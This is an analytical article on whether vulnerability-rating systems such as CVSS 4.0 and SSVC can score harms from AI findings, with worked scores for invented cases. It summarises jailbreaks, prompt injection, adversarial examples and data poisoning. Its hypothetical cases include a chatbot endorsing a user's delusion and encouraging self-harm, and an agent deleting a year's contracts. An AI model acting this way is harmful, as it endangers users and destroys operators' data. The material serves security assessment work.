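# Rating the harm of AI findings beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability

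## How does a severity rating use confidentiality, integrity and availability?

In information security, a severity rating is a judgement of how bad it would be if someone exploited a flaw in a system. Security teams usually base it on whether an attacker could damage the confidentiality of information, its integrity, or the availability of the system that holds it. Practitioners call these three properties the triad. A popular rating standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), gives the loss of each property a number and combines those numbers with the ease of the attack into a score from 0 to 10.

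This practice partly fits AI products. A chatbot runs on servers and reads databases, so it can leak data as any other program can. But people who test AI systems also report models that write abusive text, explain how to carry out an attack, or talk a user into a bad decision, without any data being leaked, changed or lost. For AI testing, "finding" therefore needs to mean any reported flaw or unwanted behaviour in an AI model or product, whether or not it counts as a security vulnerability. Older usage is narrower. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives "findings" as another name for instances of a vulnerable product, meaning the particular computers or services that run it.

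### Who rates a finding, and what the rating decides

The vendor usually gives a vulnerability its first rating. FIRST, the US-based non-profit that owns CVSS, expects the organisation that maintains a product to score its flaws, or a third party to do so on its behalf. Largely the same organisations decide which vulnerabilities enter the public record. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, an international catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, delegates this work to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Many CNAs are the suppliers of the affected products. Others are researchers, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

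Until 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, added its own severity score to every entry, even where the CNA had already supplied one. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reported in April that NIST no longer does this routinely, though users can still request a separate score by email. The vendor's score is now often the only one. In SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction*, one practitioner advises readers to trust the vendor closest to the code and then verify the score in their own context. That is reasonable for a company that runs the software itself, but a customer of somebody else's hosted chatbot has fewer ways to check the score.

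Severity ratings help teams decide which flaws to fix first. Spring and colleagues describe CVSS as a common way to tell vulnerability managers, who have to triage, how severe a flaw is in technical terms. Having an identifier can also affect whether a flaw gets patched. When US government rules call for patching all known vulnerabilities, readers usually take "known" to mean listed in the national database, which accepts only entries with a CVE identifier. Severity also affects disclosure. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CNA should publicly disclose a vulnerability and give it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the CNA and the supplier needs to act on it or assess the risk. Bug bounties commonly pay more for more severe flaws, so the rating can determine what the finder earns.

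### The three properties

FIRST defines confidentiality as limiting access to information, and its disclosure, to authorised users. A webmail bug that lets one subscriber open another's inbox breaches it. Integrity is the trustworthiness and veracity of information, and a payroll site loses it if an employee can change the bank account that receives a colleague's salary. Availability means that people can reach the system and its resources. Someone who crashes a booking site with a malformed request removes its availability, and someone who fills its disk or uses up its processor time reduces it. Confidentiality and integrity apply to the data that a component uses, while availability applies to the component itself.

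For each property, the analyst chooses None, Low or High. High covers a total loss, but also a smaller one with a direct and serious impact, such as the theft of a single administrator's password. Low covers a partial loss in which attackers cannot choose what they obtain, or obtain only a limited amount, and the affected component suffers no direct, serious loss. This definition refers only to loss suffered by the component, not by the person whose data it held.

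FIRST also tells analysts to count only what an attacker gains from the exploit. If an attacker could already read a file and the flaw also lets them write to it, the analyst records a loss of integrity and leaves confidentiality at None. The outcome must be a reasonable, final one that the analyst is confident an attacker can achieve, which rules out long chains of speculation.

### Severity and risk

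Severity is narrower than risk, which also depends on how likely an attack is and what the affected organisation stands to lose. A flaw in booking software has the same severity wherever the software runs, but it may pose a far greater risk to a hospital than to a village library. FIRST's CVSS 3.1 user guide has a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk", and the Spanish response team INCIBE-CERT warned in *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* against using CVSS as the only tool for assessing risk. People still conflate the two. For example, IBM's product documentation, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, describes the standard as a way to rate "the severity and risk" of computer system security.

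The CVSS base score, the part that vendors normally publish, includes how easy an attack is. Ease differs from likelihood, because an easy attack may still attract no attackers. CVSS keeps evidence about actual exploitation in a separate group of metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) lists other factors as outside the standard's scope, including regulatory requirements, the number of customers affected, monetary losses, threats to life or property, and damage to reputation. FIRST expects each organisation to weigh these in its own process. That arrangement is sensible for conventional software but awkward for AI findings, because the only harm a model does may be to endanger a user or embarrass its owner, which CVSS does not score.

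### Two definitions of a vulnerability

Someone has to decide that a flaw is a vulnerability before anyone rates it. The CVE Program's older definition describes a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware which, when exploited, "results in a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, OR availability", so a flaw that affects none of the three doesn't qualify. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* and a page of NIST's database still quote that wording.

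The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a vulnerability-handling body at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a different test. Its *Vulnerability* defines the term as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy is the set of rules, written or understood, on who may do what with a system. CERT/CC does not tie harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability either. Its examples of impact include access to private data, control of a computer, physical damage and bodily injury.

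Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about orders. If a visitor gets it to show another customer's order, both definitions apply, because the order was confidential and the visitor had no right to see it. If the visitor instead gets it to produce a stream of abuse, the older CVE wording excludes the case, because nothing has leaked, changed or stopped working. Under CERT/CC's wording, the answer depends on whether the shop's ban on abusive replies is a security policy or only a content policy, meaning a provider's rules on what its model may say or help with. That definition includes no test for telling the two apart.

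The CVE Program has since moved towards CERT/CC's definition. Its current definition has a clause about the triad and a clause about security policy, separated by a semicolon, and the same wording was already in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). The semicolon leaves it unclear whether a flaw must satisfy both clauses or just one. A neighbouring rule suggests that one is enough. Under that rule, CNAs should not recognise a vulnerability that has no security impact, but the examples of security impact include "another violation of security policy" as well as greater access for an attacker and reduced availability.

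The CVE Program's 2026 rules also bar a CNA from deciding whether to assign an identifier solely on the ground that the technology is AI, and a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should lean towards assigning one. However, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique does not normally count as a vulnerability. A vendor could plausibly cite that rule against many jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

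The disagreement dates from early in the catalogue's history, when the CVE Program's editorial board concluded that no definition of a vulnerability was acceptable to the entire community. Some members wanted a core of flaws that directly allow an attacker to compromise a system. Others had a broader class in mind, including problems that violate some security policies and contribute to an attack but are not sufficient for one. By 2020, as Spring and colleagues record, the programme disclaimed any strict definition in its rules and left most of the decision to the CNAs.

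The definition a CNA applies determines only whether a flaw gets an identifier. Separate organisations run CVE and CVSS, and the two have no official tie. A finding can therefore qualify as a vulnerability because it violates a security policy, and then be scored under CVSS, which counts only losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

### The base score, step by step

CVSS 3.1 builds its base score from an impact part and an exploitability part. The simpler version of the formula is for "unchanged scope", which means that the flaw affects only resources under the same security authority (the mechanism that enforces access control) as the flawed component. FIRST gives it as follows:

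impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A stand for the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each takes the value 0 for None, 0.22 for Low or 0.56 for High. Because the formula multiplies what remains of each property, each further loss adds less than it would alone. The first High adds about 3.6 points to the impact part, the second 1.6 and the third 0.7.

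These constants reflect experts' judgments about a set of real software vulnerabilities, not measurements of harm. FIRST's working group assigned metric values and a severity group to each vulnerability, then worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the parameters until the formula reproduced those groups, with a tolerance of half a point.

In the earlier example, a visitor gets the shop's chatbot to show another customer's order. We assume that the chatbot and the order records fall under one security authority, so scope is unchanged, and that the attack is as easy as possible. The visitor works over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), has no account (0.85) and needs nobody else to do anything (0.85). Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.887.

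The impact depends on how much the visitor can get. If the chatbot reveals an order that the visitor could not choose, confidentiality is Low. The impact part of the score is 6.42 × 0.22, or 1.412, and the total of 5.299 rounds up to 5.3, which FIRST labels Medium. If the visitor can call up any order, confidentiality is High. The impact part rises to 3.595 and the total to 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5, labelled High. If the shop let only logged-in customers use the chatbot, the same two leaks would score lower, at 4.3 and 6.5, because the attacker would need an ordinary account.

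| Confidentiality / integrity / availability | Impact part | Base score, easiest attack | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / None / None | 0 | 0.0 | None |
| Low / None / None | 1.412 | 5.3 | Medium |
| High / None / None | 3.595 | 7.5 | High |
| High / High / None | 5.177 | 9.1 | Critical |
| High / High / High | 5.873 | 9.8 | Critical |

If the same visitor makes the chatbot write abuse just as easily, all three losses are None, so the product in the formula is 1 × 1 × 1 and the impact part is zero. Exploitability is still 3.887, so adding the two parts and rounding up would give 3.9, the top of the Low band. But however easy the attack is, CVSS sets the base score to 0 when impact is zero or less, a rule that also appears in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. By comparison, a leak of one stray order still scores 1.6 even when it takes the hardest attack the formula allows, with physical access,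 high complexity, administrator's privileges and another person's help.

Scoring a bug 0 when it doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability makes sense for ordinary software, because a bug that harms nobody doesn't belong in a repair queue, even if anyone can trigger it. But with AI findings, a harmless oddity and a serious harm outside those three categories both score 0.

Local adjustment does not help much. CVSS 3.1 lets an organisation multiply the weight of each property by between 0.5 and 1.5 to suit its business, but a loss of zero stays at zero whatever the weight. An analyst can also override the vendor's values, but could raise the abusive reply's score above zero only by recording a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability that did not occur.

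### Vulnerable and subsequent systems in CVSS 4.0

In CVSS 3.1, when a flaw in one component harmed another under a different security authority, the analyst rated the losses of whichever component was harmed more. In version 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, analysts rate the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and again for subsequent systems, meaning anything outside it that the exploit affects.

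FIRST defines the system under assessment as a set of computing logic with "a coherent function and set of security policies". Parts that serve only that system belong to it, so a database that only a smart speaker uses is part of the speaker. By the same reasoning, if the shop's order database serves only the chatbot, a leaked order is a loss to the vulnerable system. If the website and the warehouse also use the database, it is a subsequent system, and the analyst records the leak there.

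Version 4.0 also replaces the formula with a lookup table. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets, and based the scores on the resulting ranking, with small adjustments within each set. The impact ratings have changed less. Apart from an added Safety value for physical injury, all six still describe losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the visitor coaxes out a password that opens the shop's separate payment system, the analyst can now record the damage to both systems. The analyst rates the abusive reply None on all six.

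## Can the harms that AI findings enable be expressed in those three terms?

An analyst who finds it absurd that an abusive reply scores 0 could read the three terms more broadly. Integrity is the obvious term to broaden, since FIRST defines it as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information" and a chatbot's replies are a kind of information. How well this works depends on the finding, so it is worth testing on several.

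### Five test cases

All five cases are invented.

- Hateful text: a user asks a general-purpose chatbot for a leaflet vilifying a religious minority and gets one that is ready to print.
- Help with an attack: a user with no training gets a chatbot to explain, correctly and in detail, how to shut down a town's water treatment plant.
- A delusion: a user believes that the neighbours can read their thoughts. Over several weeks a chatbot agrees, and eventually it advises the user to stop seeing a doctor.
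- A screenshot: a visitor persuades a bank's support chatbot to recommend a rival bank and posts a picture of the reply, which a newspaper prints.
- An agent: an employee asks an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, to tidy a shared drive. It deletes the only copies of a year's contracts, which its permissions allow.

The scores below use the CVSS 3.1 formula, with the impact ratings defined as in version 4.0. They all assume the easiest possible attack, so that only the impact ratings can affect the score. The delusion and contracts cases have no attacker, so scoring them as attacks already stretches the standard.

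### The strict reading

Read strictly, integrity concerns the data a system holds or uses. Under FIRST's standard, a system loses integrity when an attacker causes "unauthorized modification of system data", or when a user can later deny having taken a critical action, for example because the system keeps poor logs.

Four of the cases are then easy to score, because the leaflet, the instructions, the agreement with the delusion and the recommendation of a rival bank are all newly written text. Nobody has read a record without permission, altered one or taken a service down, so the analyst chooses None for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the score is 0.

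The case of the deleted contracts is harder to score, because data was lost. But the agent had permission to delete files, so the deletion was not unauthorised, and the definition of an availability loss describes an attacker who can deny others access to resources. On the strictest reading, this case also scores 0, though an analyst could reasonably disagree. If an intruder had deleted the same files, the company would have lost the same contracts, but the analyst would have recorded High losses of integrity and availability, for a score of 9.1.

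A good argument for being this strict is that it gives the score a definite meaning. Reputational damage and threats to life are outside the scope of CVSS, so 0 is the correct score under its rules. But all five findings then get the same score as a harmless oddity.

Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, describe the same gap. They argue that a flaw in an AI system may make its decisions worse without affecting any of the three properties, and that CVSS reflects this poorly. They call for new metrics specific to AI. However, several that they suggest, such as sensitivity to adversarial examples (inputs crafted to fool a model) and susceptibility to data poisoning, measure how easily someone can attack a model. These metrics would not help an analyst compare the leaflet with the water plant.

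### The broad reading

Two phrases in the standard could be read more broadly. One is "trustworthiness and veracity". The other is in the definition of a High integrity rating, which covers a total loss of integrity "or a complete loss of protection". FIRST's example is an attacker who can modify any file the system protects, so "protection" presumably means the protection of data. Out of that context, though, the phrase could also describe the failure of a safety filter.

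The hateful leaflet makes false claims about the minority, and the safeguard against hate speech failed completely. Both justify a High rating for integrity and a score of 7.5. But the safeguard also fails completely when the chatbot writes a single slur, so the slur scores 7.5 too.

Veracity does not help the analyst rate the attack instructions, which are dangerous because they are accurate. The analyst has to rely on the loss of protection instead, or use confidentiality, treating the dangerous knowledge as restricted information that the model has disclosed to someone who should not have it. Rating one of these High gives a score of 7.5 and rating both High gives 9.1, but neither score reflects the possible harm to the town's water.

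The delusion fits "veracity" best, since the chatbot gives false information to someone who relies on it. But on that reading, every wrong answer is a loss of integrity, even a wrong date in a history essay. The analyst must then rate the loss Low or High. A partial loss is High only if it has a serious consequence for the vulnerable system. The chatbot still works as well as before, so a literal reading gives Low and a score of 5.3. An analyst who counts the consequence for the user would choose High, which gives 7.5. Neither score shows that the harm built up over weeks or that it fell on someone who was already unwell.

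With the screenshot, the analyst could argue that the chatbot can no longer be trusted for information about the bank, and again choose Low or High. But the bank is worried about the newspaper coverage, not about one odd reply to one visitor, and a forged screenshot might have embarrassed it just as much.

The broad reading, which counts any unwanted deletion regardless of who authorised it, describes the loss of the contracts fairly well. Integrity and availability are both High, and the score is 9.1. But these ratings don't show the cause, so someone who sees them will suspect an intruder and look for a patch, when the company needs to reconsider what it lets the agent delete.

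| Test case | Strict score | Losses on the broad reading | Broad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful text | 0.0 | Integrity High | 7.5 |
| Help with an attack | 0.0 | Integrity High, possibly confidentiality High | 7.5 or 9.1 |
| Delusion | 0.0 | Integrity Low or High | 5.3 or 7.5 |
| Screenshot | 0.0 | Integrity Low or High | 5.3 or 7.5 |
| Agent deletes contracts | 0.0 | Integrity High, availability High | 9.1 |

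The broad scores get the findings into a repair queue, which a score of 0 may not do, but they rank the findings poorly. The bank's embarrassment can score as high as the instructions for shutting down a water plant, and the lost contracts can score higher than both.

If an analyst tried to preserve the ranking by choosing Low for harms that seem minor and High for grave ones, the values would no longer have the meanings the standard gives them, and two analysts would have no common rule for choosing between them. FIRST requires anyone who publishes CVSS scores to also publish the vector string, a line of abbreviations that lists every rating, so that others can see how the score was derived. A reader who saw High for integrity in that string would wrongly expect that someone can tamper with data.

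### From a wrong label to a car crash

Spring and colleagues encountered this problem in 2020, in a thought experiment about giving machine-learning flaws CVE identifiers and CVSS scores. Their example was a flaw that CERT/CC had already described in a public note. An attacker can craft inputs that make a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, give almost any wrong answer if it was trained by gradient descent. This common training method adjusts a model's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors.

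The authors rated each CVSS 3.1 metric in turn. In the worst case, the attack works over a network, an attacker can automate it, and it needs no account or help from anyone else. The harm can spread beyond the flawed component because the classifier may be steering a car or a robot. They rated integrity High, following a taxonomy by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard that would treat forced misclassification as an integrity failure. They also rated availability High, because the same flaw might make a Tesla on autopilot change lanes and crash. Even with confidentiality at None, the score was 10.0.

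Much of that score comes from counting harm beyond the classifier. An analyst who stops at the wrong label, and records only a High loss of integrity in the classifier, scores the flaw at 7.5. If the analyst also counts the loss of integrity in the car, the same flaw scores 8.6, because the formula has a variant for harm that spreads to other components. Recording the crash as a loss of availability brings the total to about 10.4, which the formula caps at 10.

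Spring and colleagues write that 10.0 is "probably not a reasonable CVSS score", or at least that it is out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They are unsure whether the flaw is exceptionally bad or CVSS is the wrong tool, but they suspect CVSS, because people already complain that it works poorly for industrial control systems, medical devices and robots. They attribute the difficulty to the instruction to assume a "reasonable worst case". An algorithm can end up in almost any product, so it is hard to say which worst cases are reasonable. Analysts must also be confident that an attacker can achieve the outcome, which should restrain their ratings, but an analyst rating an algorithm does not know whether it will be used in a car, for example.

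Rating a particular trained model instead of the algorithm behind it is of limited help. The authors' example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two popular models for detecting people in images. The T-shirt is a nuisance if a shop uses the model to count visitors, but it could cause a death if a car relies on the model to brake for pedestrians. Assuming the worst case gives a score above 9.0 for this flaw and, the authors presumed, for most flaws in trained models. They also noted that every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. A security team could therefore expect a critical finding for every model it used.

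By the same reasoning, the help with an attack scores 10.0 if the analyst assumes that the user goes on to shut down the plant. A determined analyst could probably link the leaflet to a damaged computer system as well. A company with a hundred findings of this kind would score them all 0 on the strict reading, and all at or near 10 on the broad reading with the worst case added. Either way, it could not use the scores to decide which finding to address first.

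Spring and colleagues mention a possible refinement. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, distinguishes the integrity of a system from the integrity of its data. An analyst using that distinction could record that a jailbroken chatbot has lost system integrity without implying that anyone has tampered with its data. This label would be more accurate, but it would not show how much harm followed.

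### Scoring 56 attacks on language models

Thought experiments don't show what happens when people score many real attacks. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) collects 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. Two of the types are jailbreaks, one with access to the model's internals and one without. The others are prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), evasion (small changes to an input that make a model misjudge it), extraction of data from a model, inference about whether particular data was in the training set, and poisoning of the training data.

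The researchers estimated that human experts would need months or even years to score all the attacks, so they used the language models GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI instead. They reviewed the models' reasoning, questioned answers that looked mistaken and averaged the results. They used three rating systems besides CVSS 3.1. DREAD averages ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact and includes business losses. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score.

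| System | Possible results | Lowest of the 56 | Highest of the 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 0 to 10 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| DREAD | Up to 10 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Apparently up to 10 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| SSVC | Four decisions, from Defer to Immediate | Defer (1 attack) | Immediate (47 attacks) |

Under CVSS, 32 of the 56 attacks rated High, 22 Medium and two Critical, and four scores (5.9, 6.8, 7.5 and 8.6) account for 35 of them. Availability was None every time, so it added nothing to any score. Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that each rating varied little within each type of attack, and concluded that existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models. In their view, these systems put too much weight on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are not the main target of such attacks. They recommend rating effects such as lost trust, misinformation, and biased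 or harmful output.

Low variation in the scores is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. Attacks of the same type resemble one another and may be about equally severe, and the authors had no independent ranking to compare with the scores. They checked their method on nine conventional vulnerabilities with published ratings, and the models reproduced the CVSS ratings exactly for seven. That is reassuring about ordinary software, where everyone agrees what a loss of integrity is. Four of the 56 CVSS scores also do not follow from the ratings printed beside them. Recalculating them would make the lowest score in the set 3.7.

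No attack scored 0, not even a jailbreak, so the language models had in effect applied the broad reading, though not consistently. GPT-4o at first rated the jailbreaks that use a model's internals as affecting only confidentiality, while the other two models rated them as affecting integrity as well. GPT-4o was then asked whether these attacks did not target integrity, given that they manipulate gradients and embeddings, which are numbers inside the model. It changed its answer, and all eight attacks ended up rated Low for confidentiality and High for integrity.

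PAIR, a jailbreak that needs no access to the target model's internals, got nearly opposite ratings under the two scoring systems. Under CVSS, its average ratings were Low for confidentiality and High for integrity. Under the OWASP Risk Rating, the same three models gave it 8 out of 10 for confidentiality and 1 out of 10 for integrity. Such a reversal is what one would expect if jailbreaks have no natural place in the triad. Human specialists might agree with one another more often, but nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with them.

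### A medical assistant and a cluster of 7.5s

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) partly defend CVSS in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break*. They accept that its ratings hardly vary when analysts score attacks on language models one by one, and propose scoring whole attack paths through a system instead. Their example is a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and can consult health records. They consider three possible goals for an attacker: interfering in medical procedures, leaking health records, or disrupting access to them.

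For each path to a goal, the authors list the steps an attacker must take and estimate how easy each one is, mostly by borrowing the ratings of similar published vulnerabilities. When a path needs several steps in sequence, they give the whole path the exploitability of its hardest step. They add impact only at the goal, rating each goal as a High loss of one property and None for the other two. They count interference in medical procedures as a loss of integrity, leaked records as a loss of confidentiality, and disrupted access as a loss of availability.

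CVSS 3.1 gives the three properties equal weight, so all three goals have the same impact, about 3.6 points. One path, which uses prompt injection to make the assistant give unsafe clinical guidance, has an exploitability of 3.89 and a score of 7.5. Several ways of stealing health records also score 7.5, and the authors report that scores across all three goals cluster around that figure. Under the broad reading, an embarrassing screenshot can also score 7.5 for a bank.

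The authors attribute the cluster to their modelling choices and warn against treating paths with equal scores as equivalent risks. They are more interested in how the figures change when the operator adds defences. If the operator secures every route an attacker could use to reach the assistant's prompts, the exploitability of the prompt-injection path drops from 3.89 to 1.62, which would lower its score from 7.5 to 5.3. This is useful for choosing between defences, but the method holds impact fixed throughout, so it cannot help decide whether unsafe guidance is worse than a leaked record.

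Some attacks did not fit the ratings for ease of attack either. CVSS 3.1 has no direct way to describe someone flooding a model with prompts to run up its owner's costs, or an agent caught in a loop of tool calls. Nagaraja and Bahsi approximated such attacks "with proxies" from the existing ratings. They acknowledge that this gives different families of attack similar values and makes the ranking less precise. The scores therefore rely on substitutes both for how an attack works and for the harm it does, with harm to a patient rated as a loss of integrity.

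### Misuse as a fourth aim

One could also keep the three terms as they are and add a fourth, as NIST (2025) does in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. For predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts, NIST sorts attacks by three aims that match the triad: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. It uses "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because researchers in the field tend to use that word, both for secrets about the model and for personal data in its training set.

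The definition of an integrity violation is already broader than the one in CVSS. It covers attacks that force a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants, even if no data changes. The misclassification flaw that Spring and colleagues discussed would count under this definition as written.

For generative AI, the taxonomy keeps these three aims and adds a fourth, which Cisco's summary calls "misuse violations". Slides by Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, define misuse as deliberately getting round an owner's technical restrictions on a system's use, such as those meant to prevent output that could harm others. NIST writes in its introduction that developers have added more protections against misuse, and that those protections have themselves become targets.

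The previous edition called the fourth aim "abuse violations", according to Robust Intelligence (2024), an AI security company. In these, an attacker uses a model's capabilities for malicious ends, for instance to produce harmful media or content that supports a cyberattack. The later definition of misuse concerns the restriction that the attacker gets round rather than what the attacker does with the output.

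The addition counts against the broad reading. Jailbreaks could have been classed under integrity, since a model that complies with a request it should refuse is performing badly against its intended objectives. The taxonomy keeps the two apart, evidently by choice, even though it defines integrity more broadly than CVSS does.

But the taxonomy sorts attacks and does not rate them. The leaflet and the attack instructions would both be misuse if the user had to get round a safeguard to obtain them, and the label does not show which is worse. If the chatbot simply complied when asked, it is doubtful whether either would count. The screenshot would qualify only if the bank had technically restricted what its chatbot could recommend. The cases of the user with the delusion and the employee with the untidy drive do not fit at all, because neither person was trying to get round anything.

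## Do existing rating systems have a place for harm to people?

A system for rating the five test cases would need to record the harm and who suffers it. Several rating systems already do this in some form. Software runs cars, insulin pumps and factory robots, so security engineers had to decide how to rate injuries long before people began reporting chatbots for giving dangerous advice.

### The Safety metric in CVSS 4.0

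CVSS 4.0 has two places to record that a flaw could injure someone. The supplier fills in one and the customer fills in the other, but only the customer's entry can change the score.

The supplier's entry is one of the supplemental metrics, which are optional notes that accompany a score. Suppliers can set it to Present or Negligible, or leave it as Not Defined. It is for systems whose intended use involves safety, such as a pacemaker. FIRST warns that a missing value doesn't mean the flaw can't harm people.

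The line between Present and Negligible comes from IEC 61508, an international standard on the safety of electronic control systems, which sorts consequences into four classes. Negligible means minor injuries at worst, Marginal means major injuries to one or more people, Critical means one death, and Catastrophic means several deaths. Present covers the last three classes, so a broken leg gets the same value as an explosion that kills several people.

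Customers make their entry in the environmental metrics, which let organisations adapt the supplier's ratings to their own environment. When customers re-rate the harm to subsequent systems, which in effect include an injured person, they can choose a value above High, called Safety, for integrity or availability. This appears in the vector string as MSI:S (modified subsequent system integrity: Safety) or MSA:S (the same for availability).

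FIRST's specification sets three conditions for using this value:

- Exploiting the flaw affects the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system.
- Someone's injury is a predictable result.
- The injury would be Marginal or worse.

Confidentiality has no Safety value. If a flaw reveals the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, the customer can record a High loss of confidentiality but not the danger to that person.

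The Safety value affects the score through the lookup table, which has three levels for harm to subsequent systems. Only a Safety value reaches the top level, so a supplier's base score can never include that level.

### A hijacked robot and a chatbot that encourages self-harm

Suppose a flaw in a factory robot lets an attacker take complete control of it over the network, and exploiting the flaw is as easy as possible. The supplier rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as High for the robot itself and None for other systems. The base score is 9.3, whether or not the supplier also marks Safety as Present.

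In one factory, people work beside the robot. The attacker can change its movements, which is a loss of integrity, and the moving arm will predictably break bones. All three conditions hold, so the factory sets MSI:S, which raises the score from 9.3 to 10.0. Another factory keeps the same robot in a locked cage, so it leaves the score at 9.3. *Enumerating Action Priority*, guidance from SEI, the institute that houses CERT/CC, gives a similar example in which physical barriers reduce a robot's potential to hurt people.

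The metric suits this case because FIRST designed it for such machines. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, FIRST described the Safety metrics as a way to make CVSS more applicable to industrial systems and connected devices.

Suppose a user tells a general-purpose chatbot that they are thinking of hurting themselves, and the chatbot encourages them. The user could die, so the possible injury is serious enough. It is debatable whether the injury is predictable. Nobody can say which users will act on such a reply, but encouraging someone who has just described a plan is foreseeably dangerous.

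The case clearly doesn't meet the condition that integrity or availability be lost, because nobody has altered the chatbot's data and the service is running normally. The operator therefore can't use MSI:S or MSA:S, and the score stays at 0. The supplier's flag is also a poor fit, because a general-purpose chatbot has no particular safety purpose and nobody has exploited anything.

The result changes if an intruder rewrites the stored instructions of a crisis helpline's chatbot so that it gives the same encouragement. The intruder has modified system data without authorisation, so integrity is lost and the Safety value applies. The rating therefore includes the danger to a caller, although it left out the same danger to the first user, who read the same words.

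This restriction comes from the written rules, not the arithmetic. The scoring sets in FIRST's specification already include combinations in which the vulnerable system loses nothing and a subsequent system has a Safety value, so FIRST could drop the restriction without adding a new set. But there is only one Safety value, so a reply that might lead one user to self-harm would get the same value as a flaw that could blow up a refinery.

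A factory's security team can enter a Safety value when it adjusts scores for its own premises, but someone using a chatbot at home does not calculate an environmental score. The supplier cannot put the Safety value in the base score for them.

### Psychological and financial harm in SSVC

SSVC, the decision-tree system, has a more detailed scale. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* defines safety as well-being, including economic, social, emotional and psychological well-being. It lists six types of harm: physical injury, strain on the people operating a system, damage to the system's own safety margins, environmental damage, financial loss and psychological harm. A flaw gets the highest level that any one type reaches. CERT/CC does not try to weigh the types finely against each other, and considers doing so "probably not possible".

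The levels take their names from IEC 61508. For the three types most relevant to chatbots, they run as follows.

| Level | Physical | Financial | Psychological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst | Several people suffer losses they cannot easily absorb | Several people need counselling or therapy |
| Marginal | Major injuries | Several people probably go bankrupt | Whole populations suffer harm that calls for counselling or therapy |
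| Critical | A death | A system such as elections or the financial grid becomes unstable | Not applicable |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | Such a system collapses | Not applicable |

Psychological harm can't be rated above Marginal, so a chatbot that left teenagers across a country needing therapy would rate the same as a machine that broke one worker's leg. The lowest value is Negligible, so a chatbot that left several users needing therapy would rate the same as one that upset nobody. The previous version of the scale separated these last two cases. It described the harm to several people in the same words but called it Minor, and it had a lower level called None.

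The user with the delusion is one person, so the psychological harm counts as Negligible at most. The chatbot that encourages self-harm can be rated Critical if the user might die. Unlike CVSS, this scale does not require a loss of integrity or availability, but it does require a vulnerability. An analyst would therefore still have to decide whether a rule against encouraging self-harm is a security policy or a content policy.

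CERT/CC also says suppliers assessing who could be harmed should consider the operators and users of their software, and know how it is commonly used about one step down the supply chain. An AI developer that licenses a model to the maker of a companion app for teenagers should therefore consider teenagers. If other firms buy the app maker's software and build it into their own products, the developer need not trace every use. CERT/CC adds that suppliers must not wilfully ignore common uses, and that contractual or legal responsibility for safety overrides this limit.

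Software with many uses is harder to rate. CERT/CC suggests that a supplier may have to estimate one overall impact, at least as severe as the worst credible one. For a general-purpose model, that could push most findings towards the top of the scale. Assuming the worst case had a similar effect when Spring and colleagues scored a classifier.

The two Safety scales do not fully match either. CERT/CC's *Safety* describes the CVSS flag as interchangeable with a coarser SSVC rating, and both as less detailed versions of the full scale. On the full scale, psychological harm across a population is Marginal, which should become Present on the coarser one. But the classes in FIRST's specification mention only injuries and deaths, so a supplier following it would probably not set the flag for such harm.

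### Separate ratings for cars, and reputation for businesses

Carmakers already rate several kinds of harm. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 international standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles, engineers describe "damage scenarios", such as a car that brakes without warning on a motorway. They rate each scenario separately for safety, financial, operational and privacy damage, as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety rating follows the injury classes of ISO 26262, an older vehicle safety standard.

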